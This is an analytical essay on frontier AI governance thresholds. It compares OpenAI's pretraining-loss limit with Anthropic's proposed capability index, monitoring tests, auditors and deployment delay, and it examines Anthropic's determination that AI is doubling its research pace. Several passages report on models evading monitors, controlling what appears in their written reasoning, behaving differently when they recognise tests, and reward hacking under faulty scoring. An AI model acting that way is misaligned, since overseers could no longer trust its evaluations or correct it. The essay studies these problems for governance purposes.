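The second model is more accurate but has a much higher loss. A limit of 0.40 would stop the first and allow the second. Differences this large are unlikely between well-trained base models, because their probabilities tend to match how often they are right. But the example shows that a developer could raise a model's loss by making it overconfident.

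Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, above all chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, though o1 scored far higher on difficult science and mathematics questions. This is a serious gap in any limit based on loss alone, and presumably one reason OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. Pachocki does not specify which ones or how to combine them.

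The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Some loss is unavoidable, because even an ideal predictor can't know which of two equally good names a programmer will choose for a variable. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 closes 13% of the remaining gap if the floor is 0.30, but 38% if it is 0.60. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. Equal steps between successive limits would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability, and companies would not know how much larger.

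### How soon a limit would matter

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A developer whose model is at 0.76 would enter Pachocki's window, at 0.70, in less than five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one.

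Whether the faster rate will last depends on its cause. Pachocki attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers the less alarming explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw does not claim that this explanation is definitely true, but thinks METR should have included it as the default.

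If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog, and companies would have more time to agree on a limit. But even if gw is right, the models at 0.76 are just as capable, and another developer's loss could drop just as suddenly if it has a similar backlog.

The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, according to thezvi, who thinks this is possible but unlikely and adds that OpenAI admits the test text is small. A small sample makes each figure less certain, but because every model predicted the same text, it should affect comparisons between models less than it affects the level of the whole curve.

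A change of tokenizer is another possible source of error. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer produced 10% fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal about 0.81 under the old one. The apparent standstill after GPT-4 would then hide a substantial improvement, and the acceleration in 2026 would look greater than it was. The switch would not explain the steep fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same 13 results in bits per byte.

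## Anthropic's reply: a benchmark index and several measures together

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees with OpenAI that loss is worth publishing but doubts that it can serve as a limit. In his article of 4 December 2026, he thanked Pachocki for releasing figures that laboratories rarely share, and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also shares OpenAI's larger aim of keeping AI systems from improving their successors without human oversight.

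His objections, as IT之家 reports them, are that a limit on loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, that developers could easily manipulate the number, and that they would respond by relying even more on reinforcement learning. He would combine several measures instead:

- an index of what finished models can do, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
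- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors who work inside the company
- a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to help build the next one.

Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three unreleased models that 机器之心 dates to August, September and November 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that we can compare only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves, because the two companies measure loss on different text and in different units.

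### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's best evidence against a limit on loss comes from OpenAI's own models. He set the losses that OpenAI had published beside the scores that the same models get on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

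o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, while its loss was 0.002 lower. A rule against any model with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a low loss will be fairly capable after ordinary post-training, but a model with a higher loss may be just as capable if its developer puts enough work into post-training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had raised a similar worry about laws based on the scale of pretraining.

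Whether a rule should have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3 depends on what the rule is meant to measure. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 to reason at length, but not GPT-4.5. If it had, the resulting model might well have beaten o3. Pachocki worries about latent abilities in a base model that someone may draw out later, and on that view GPT-4.5 was the right model to stop. Anthropic's index instead measures the abilities a developer has drawn out so far.

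All seven models also date from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI's loss was hardly moving, so loss could not explain much of the difference in their scores. Loss and scores have moved together more recently, at least at Anthropic. Its internal model of November 2026 has a much lower loss than its predecessors and, 机器之心 reports, scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company has released.

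Over a longer period, each measure seems to have shown a change that the other did not, so a regulator watching only one would have missed something important. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss curve shows no such acceleration that year. Cotra and Denain found that the loss curve turned sharply downwards in 2026, but *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, reports that the public index did not speed up a second time. Anthropic's models did start to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, but this mostly let the company catch up with a frontier that OpenAI's models had been setting. The public index covers few unreleased models, so it may be late to reflect better pretraining.

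### From many benchmarks to one score

A plain average of benchmark scores would be a bad index, because companies run different models on different tests, and 50% on a hard test means more than 80% on an easy one. The ECI uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and links them with a logistic curve:

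expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, a, determines how quickly scores rise with ability. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, the abilities in Kaplan's table would give scores of 21% for GPT-4o, 43% for GPT-4.5, 56% for o1 and 71% for o3.

Researchers start with only the scores, so a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes whose predictions come closest to all the scores. Examiners use the same approach, called item response theory, to compare pupils who sat different exam papers.

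The method can compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and an easy one has a difficulty of 130. Model A scores 73% on it, which puts A's ability at 140. Model A scores 27% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 150. Model B has been tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 50%, so its ability is 150, ten points above A's. A real index has far more scores than this calculation needs, and no set of abilities and difficulties fits them all exactly, so the program looks for the values that fit best overall.

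The ECI scale has no natural zero or unit. For this reason, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ. An IQ step from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as a step from 85 to 100, and the modeller's assumptions determine the size of each step. This matters much more for a series of equally spaced limits than for a single limit, which only requires models to be in the right order around one value. Loss has a similar problem as it nears its unknown floor.

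### How far an index resists gaming

An index makes gaming a single test much less useful. Suppose a model of ability 142.5 scores 56% on each of 20 benchmarks, all like the invented one above. If the questions of one benchmark leak into its training data and it scores 95% there, its ability estimated from that test alone would be 169, but the index would rise only to 143.3.

A developer near a limit wants a low score instead, but one bad result doesn't help much either. If the model deliberately scored zero on one of the 20 tests, its index would fall only to 141.4.

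Careless testing is more effective because it affects every score. Testers who give the model few tools and little time to reason might lower all 20 scores by 10 percentage points, which would bring the index down to 138.5, below a limit of 140. Kaplan is right that developers can manipulate loss, but testing a model half-heartedly is easier than changing its tokenizer or training text. An advantage of an index is that outsiders can rerun public benchmarks on any released model, whereas they almost never get access to a base model.

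Training on tasks that resemble the tests also raises many scores at once. If this raised all 20 scores by 10 points, the index would reach 146.7, even if the model had improved at little else. The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that benchmarks partly depend on the models they measure, since people write new tests around what current models can nearly do. It suggests that the 2024 acceleration, which appears in both the ECI and METR's measure of the length of tasks models can complete, might therefore come from a shared flaw in measurement.

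The index's owner has considerable influence over the result through the choice of benchmarks. Suppose a model has an ability of 150 in programming and 140 in everything else. Its index is 144.7 if 10 of the 20 tests cover programming, and 147.8 if 16 do. A limit of 146 would allow the model under the first mix and stop it under the second, and a company could defend either mix.

Scores can also change when a new model or benchmark is added, because the program estimates them all together. A model just below a limit could therefore cross it at the next update without having changed. The estimates are uncertain even between updates. Epoch's table gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a limit of 155 would be above the estimate but well within the interval.

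Rule-makers could prevent retroactive changes by freezing the list of benchmarks, along with their difficulties and slopes, when they set the limit. But as models improve, a frozen list becomes worse at telling them apart. On the invented benchmark, a model of ability 180 scores 98.2% and one of ability 190 scores 99.3%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. The rule would have to specify in advance how to add new tests to the index, and should probably require running them on several older models first so that old and new scores stay on the same scale.

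Anthropic's index also differs from Epoch's. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic copied Epoch's program and extended it with its own data. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests with the public ones, so the two versions' scores are not directly comparable, and Gemini 3 Pro's 154 can't be placed in Kaplan's table. Outsiders can't recompute the result, as with OpenAI's private code, and Anthropic also chooses the tests. Epoch's version seems the better starting point for an agreement between competitors, with some secret tests kept by a neutral body.

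### Moving effort to what the limit leaves out

Kaplan's most important objection concerns what developers would do after a limit on loss took effect. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in 1991. In their multitask model, an employee divides limited effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, even if they matter just as much.

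Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, restate the model for AI systems, which they treat as the party doing the tasks. The system gives each task a weight:

weight of a measured task = λ × reward + (1 − λ) × true value

weight of an unmeasured task = (1 − λ) × true value

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how far behaviour follows the measure instead of the task's true value. Suppose two tasks each have a true value of 1, only the measured one carries a reward, also of 1, and λ is 0.5. The system then gives the measured task a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. If the quality of each task grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the system puts 80% of its effort into the measured task, although an even split would be best.

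A limit on loss reverses the direction. It restricts the activity that the rule-maker measures, so effort flows to the one that nobody measures. Suppose a company has 100 units of effort, spends p on pretraining and r on post-training, and gets

ability = 2√p + 2√r

Without a limit it does best by splitting the effort evenly. The figures below show what happens when a rule caps pretraining:

| Situation | p | r | Ability |
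|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50 | 50 | 28.3 |
| Cap of 25, post-training unchanged | 25 | 50 | 24.1 |
| Cap of 25, spare effort moved to post-training | 25 | 75 | 27.3 |
| Cap of 8.7, spare effort moved to post-training | 8.7 | 91.3 | 25.0 |

Halving pretraining would reduce the model's ability by 15% if the company changed nothing else, but by only 3% if it moved the freed effort to post-training. To bring ability down to 25, the rule-maker would have to cut pretraining by more than four-fifths, and the company would then spend over 90% of its effort on post-training. If the rule limited ability itself to 25, the company could comply with 39 units each of pretraining and post-training, and would have no reason to favour either.

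These results depend on the assumption that post-training can replace pretraining. Pachocki's account suggests otherwise, since he thinks post-training draws out what pretraining has put in. An extreme version of his view would be

ability = 4 × √(the smaller of p and r)

With an even split this also gives 28.3, but a cap of 25 on pretraining lowers ability to 20, and no amount of extra post-training makes up the difference. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows that OpenAI had plenty of room for post-training at an almost constant loss. The case for a limit on loss depends heavily on how much room remains at today's losses, which the gap doesn't show.

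Kaplan also thinks the shift towards reinforcement learning could make models less safe. A model trained on tasks with faulty scoring can learn to maximise its score instead of doing the task properly, and may pick up other bad habits. He points to Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better. IT之家 gives the results as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the scores improve as the pretrained models get larger. If that holds, a rule that favours small pretrained models with heavy post-training would encourage developers to build less safe models. The evidence is weak, though, because the four models probably differ in more than size, and Kaplan warns that larger models are better at noticing when they are being tested.

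An index of finished models also leaves things unmeasured. Wang and Huang argue that the gaps grow quickly once a model can use tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need a separate test. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 20 tools make 190, and a company's testing budget is unlikely to grow that fast. Their proof that test coverage shrinks towards zero treats every interacting pair as a separate aspect of quality. That seems too pessimistic, because a model that handles 50 pairs well will usually handle the next one. But their argument is a fair warning against basing a limit on question-and-answer tests while companies deploy models that run software for hours.

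### Monitoring tests, auditors and a delay

Testing whether a model can evade monitoring comes closer to what both companies say they care about than loss or an index does. Pachocki expects better-pretrained models to be harder to oversee. Kaplan accepts that such models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when told to. But he still thinks monitors can catch specific misconduct, such as breaking out of a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if developers make the monitors more capable as the models grow.

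However, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, though the researchers might have expected the opposite. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. This suggests that such tests are more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often one will misbehave. Applying a threshold requires that estimate, because the threshold is a maximum acceptable rate of evasion.

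The main difficulty in tracking AI's effect on the speed of research is defining a doubling of progress. Tracking it also requires information that only the company has, which is one reason Kaplan wants resident auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams.

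The early results are mixed. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see a good deal of confidential evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. thezvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. An auditor could confirm that a score is below a limit without revealing how the company achieved it, so secrecy hinders enforcing a threshold less than it hinders informing the public. But the auditor would need the right to run the tests and announce a failure.

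Unlike the other proposals, the delay applies whatever score a new model gets, so nobody can shorten it by lowering a benchmark score. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, and wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that safety research is exempt and that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety research and other work. Much research fits both descriptions. Better methods for supervising a model during reinforcement learning, for example, can make it both safer and more capable.

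### How to combine the measures

Kaplan's position is closer to OpenAI's than press coverage suggested, which presented his article as a rejection of OpenAI's plan. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is a strong argument against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's essay for OpenAI had already proposed adding other measurements. Kaplan specifies which ones. Before Kaplan's reply, thezvi had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had failed to name a concrete metric.

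Neither Faisal nor IT之家 reports what value of Kaplan's index would trigger anything, or how to reach a verdict when the measures disagree. Each company knows how its own unreleased models score, so outsiders have reason to want these details settled before the next models arrive.

The details could decide everything. Suppose companies agree to watch both loss and Anthropic's index, and consider a loss below 0.88 or an index of 145 or more to be a warning. The published figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 then allow every possible outcome:

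| Rule | GPT-4.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the loss gives a warning | stopped | allowed |
| Stop if the index gives a warning | allowed | stopped |
| Stop if either gives a warning | stopped | stopped |
| Stop only if both do | allowed | allowed |

A committee that chose its rule after seeing these numbers could justify whatever it wanted. Requiring both warnings would repeat the mistake of the 2022 chip limits, since a developer could hold back on pretraining and make up the difference in post-training. Stopping at either warning removes most of that incentive because the heavier post-training would show up in the index. However, it also produces more false alarms.

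A developer can measure loss during pretraining, but the index and the monitoring tests need a finished model. An agreement could therefore use loss to decide when a company must pause and call in the auditors, and the other tests to decide whether it may then use the model. Heavy post-training of an older base model would need a separate trigger, such as an increase of five points on the index since the last audit. The companies would still have to agree on a pass mark for the monitoring tests before anyone ran them.

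## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

One measure Kaplan proposed is how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety policy under which the company tested Opus 4, already sets a threshold for this. Anthropic meets the threshold when AI assistance doubles the pace at which its models improve. New dangers could then appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. The threshold's wording is public, but Anthropic chooses the evidence, takes the measurements and announces the result. On 10 November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it had met the threshold.

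### How the wording changed

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times and logs the changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The February wording below comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Version | Date | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | none of its own |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
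| 2.1 | March 2025 | two levels: automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | a doubling of progress in capabilities, not of researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | as in 3.1, but AI help that only offsets a slowdown does not count |

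Under the July wording, Anthropic can meet the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also meet it through "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The new rate is double both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
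- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so Anthropic would have to see an 81-fold gain in a single year for the rate to have doubled.

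The July revision made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year on some index, and still do, but would now improve by only 5 without AI. AI has doubled the pace compared with no AI, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic argues that the trend might well continue at a steady rate in such a case, whereas it wants to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. It admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

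The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic declared the change and explained it, as medical researchers should under CONSORT. But a company invites suspicion when it narrows its own test as it approaches the threshold. METR later judged that Anthropic might have crossed this threshold by 15 July, a week after the revision.

No version of the threshold since 2024 has named the tests that decide whether a model has reached it. Anthropic used to specify evaluations beforehand, but now it makes a case that its models are still far enough from a threshold. It explained that fixed tests may miss new risks, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve them in advance. Both reasons are fair, but this approach leaves the measure undecided, and the first step in a pre-commitment is to fix the measure.

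### What Anthropic used as evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic was still testing whether its models could automate entry-level research, and it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not. However, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling this out had become harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

In its risk report that month, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR reviewed the report in May and found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents and answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR added that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated all of it. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on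 its own tests and the absence of any public report of such automation.

Task suites, which are sets of research problems for models, soon stopped helping as well. Anthropic's best suites had saturated by the time of the August risk report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so a high score no longer showed how far a model was from the threshold. The company's version of the ECI, which it uses to track the pace of progress, therefore mattered more. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed.

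METR had access to a private version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that, by METR's calculation, the private report's figures implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Still, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July.

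The estimates rose through the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Estimated speed-up | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | less than 2 | not met |
| 1 September | card for Mythos 5.1 | in line with existing trends | low risk |
| 22 September | card for Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 | no sustained doubling |
| by early November | card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | none reported |
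| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 | threshold left to Anthropic |
| 9 November | card for Mythos 5.2 | none reported | not met by this model, with uncertainty |
| 10 November | amended prospectus | none given | met, judging by expected progress |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the figures for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was well below the company's human researchers and that METR's tests supported this.

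METR worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff for eleven weeks before making its assessment. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. After considering other evidence, METR put the overall speed-up at about 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. Its figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

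### Not met on Monday, met on Tuesday

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and warned in it that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it told investors that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A week later it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged in the system card that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus again to report that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

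Both statements can be true because the card was about Mythos 5.2, while the filing was about where Anthropic's research was heading. The policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it either observes or expects. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year before AI helped with research, released models gained 17 points over the past year, and the company expects its next models to gain 22 points next year. A doubling would be 20 points a year, so the company expects one even though no released model shows it.

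Counting expectations makes sense because faster progress appears in benchmark scores only after researchers have finished the work behind it and trained a model. A company that waits for the scores will act too late. Zinner thinks the clause matters because Anthropic wrote in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators.

The clause also makes the verdict much harder to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Its forecasts for future models were among the material it had kept METR from publishing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish, the Anthropic founder, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially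 sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

Some observers thought the company was late. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She took no part in her employer's assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, titled his section on this finding in the card "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

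Anthropic's incentives in November were mixed. An acceleration could worry regulators but attract investors. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, but it would not be sued for reading its own voluntary policy generously. This may be why the determination appeared in a securities filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

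### Why a doubling is hard to measure

How fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 without AI can only be estimated. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this share very uncertain.

The uncertainty affects the verdict because Anthropic has two baselines, its old rate and the rate it would have had without AI. If the old rate is 1, the current rate is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, the rate without AI would have been about 1.18. On METR's central figures, then, Anthropic was close to doubling its old rate, but AI had multiplied the rate without AI by only 1.6, well short of doubling it. Doubling it would require a current rate of about 2.4, which is still within METR's interval. By this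 rough arithmetic, both Cotra and the sceptics could be reading the same report correctly.

The old rate is also an estimate. METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. If an index now rises by 19 points a year, that is 1.9 times a baseline of 10 points a year but only 1.6 times a baseline of 12. If the scores at the start and end of the year could each be off by 2 points, the true gain could be from 15 to 23 points, or 1.5 to 2.3 times the baseline of 10.

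The ECI's arbitrary scale is a bigger problem here than for a single limit, because measuring a doubling of the pace requires a point gained in 2026 to represent as much progress as one gained in 2024. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much models have improved at other tasks.

The result also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. METR's estimate rests partly on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Outsiders can't test those models, so they couldn't have got 1.9 from public data.

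Staff surveys seem to offer a way around the index, but they measure something else. Cotra explains why doubling the pace of capabilities takes a much larger increase in researchers' output. If compute keeps tripling every year, as in Anthropic's example, an 81-fold year requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If their labour and their experiments matter equally, then

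speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute for experiments, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and estimates roughly 4 to 9 times. Since each improvement is harder to find than the last, she raises this to perhaps 10 for researchers today.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Mythos 5. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. The agreement between a casual poll and a simple model with several guessed inputs shouldn't count for much, though it suggests that a self-reported figure of 2 would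 be far too low to meet the threshold.

### A measure of who leads the work

Another candidate metric is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

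This index is useful for a threshold because it does not depend on a guess about how fast progress would be without AI, and it can rise before any new model's benchmark scores do. It would have given Anthropic the kind of early warning its policy needs.

But the share of work that AI leads does not measure speed. Suppose Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace. The work would take 74% as long, so the speed-up would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. Claude would have to lead half of the work to double the speed this way. METR learned at Anthropic that AI contributes mainly by assisting researchers rather than by working on its own, so most of the current acceleration probably comes from work that people still lead.

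The index's worst weakness as a threshold is probably that Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A newer model may rate the same task differently, so part of a rise in the index could come from the change of model. The company also decides what counts as leading. It could lower the number by having an employee approve each plan, which would have little effect on who does the thinking. An outside auditor could make the index much more trustworthy by having people rate a random sample of tasks and by running the same version of the rating model on old and new work.

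### What the determination changed

Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and the implications of meeting the threshold, and that it would publish further reports. McCandlish had already promised an analysis of Anthropic's pace and of where it stood relative to its own policy.

In the July policy, Anthropic lists what it plans to do about automated research:

- run ambitious security projects
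- log all critical AI development and search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems
- test its models systematically for misalignment
- find weaknesses in its safeguards better than outside bug hunters do
- publish risk reports that at least one independent expert has reviewed.

Some of this work was already under way before the determination. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks the goal about finding weaknesses as complete on 6 October, after the company compared an automated system with its bug bounty programmes.

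Crossing the threshold is supposed to have two firmer consequences. Anthropic must get a full external review of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information. It must also delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that it concludes has crossed the research threshold. Its November determination was about expected models and the company's overall pace, and it had just judged that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic could therefore report that it had met the threshold without yet having a highly capable model, so neither consequence would apply. A future version of the policy could close this gap by attaching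 both consequences to the determination itself.

Anthropic did slow down in one respect. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, attributed the delay of at least six weeks to higher standards for safety and security, and denied that any incident had prompted it. The threshold's wording did not require the delay, because its clause about a clear lead does not apply. OpenAI is either close behind Anthropic or ahead of it.

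### Revising the consequence

Anthropic used to attach a much stronger consequence to its thresholds. Until February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model that had passed a threshold only when the required safeguards were in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause development. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following unilaterally.

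Anthropic reasoned that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

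Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the change in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. He also granted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that this impression came from Anthropic's own staff, who had told him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

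The commenter's point is hard to dismiss, even if Karnofsky is right about the text. People outside the company relied on the pledge because they expected it to hold when it became hard to keep. Anthropic's argument about competition is also plausible, but the company could have made the same argument in 2023, when it adopted the pledge.

OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, in April 2025. Under the revision, OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasons that such a release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much its own precautions can achieve. To lower the requirements, OpenAI must confirm the rival's release, announce the change publicly, judge that the change adds little to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

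These conditions prevent OpenAI from using the mere possibility of an unsafe rival as an excuse. But if every leading company adopted the same clause, their safeguards could all fall to just above those of the least careful developer. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

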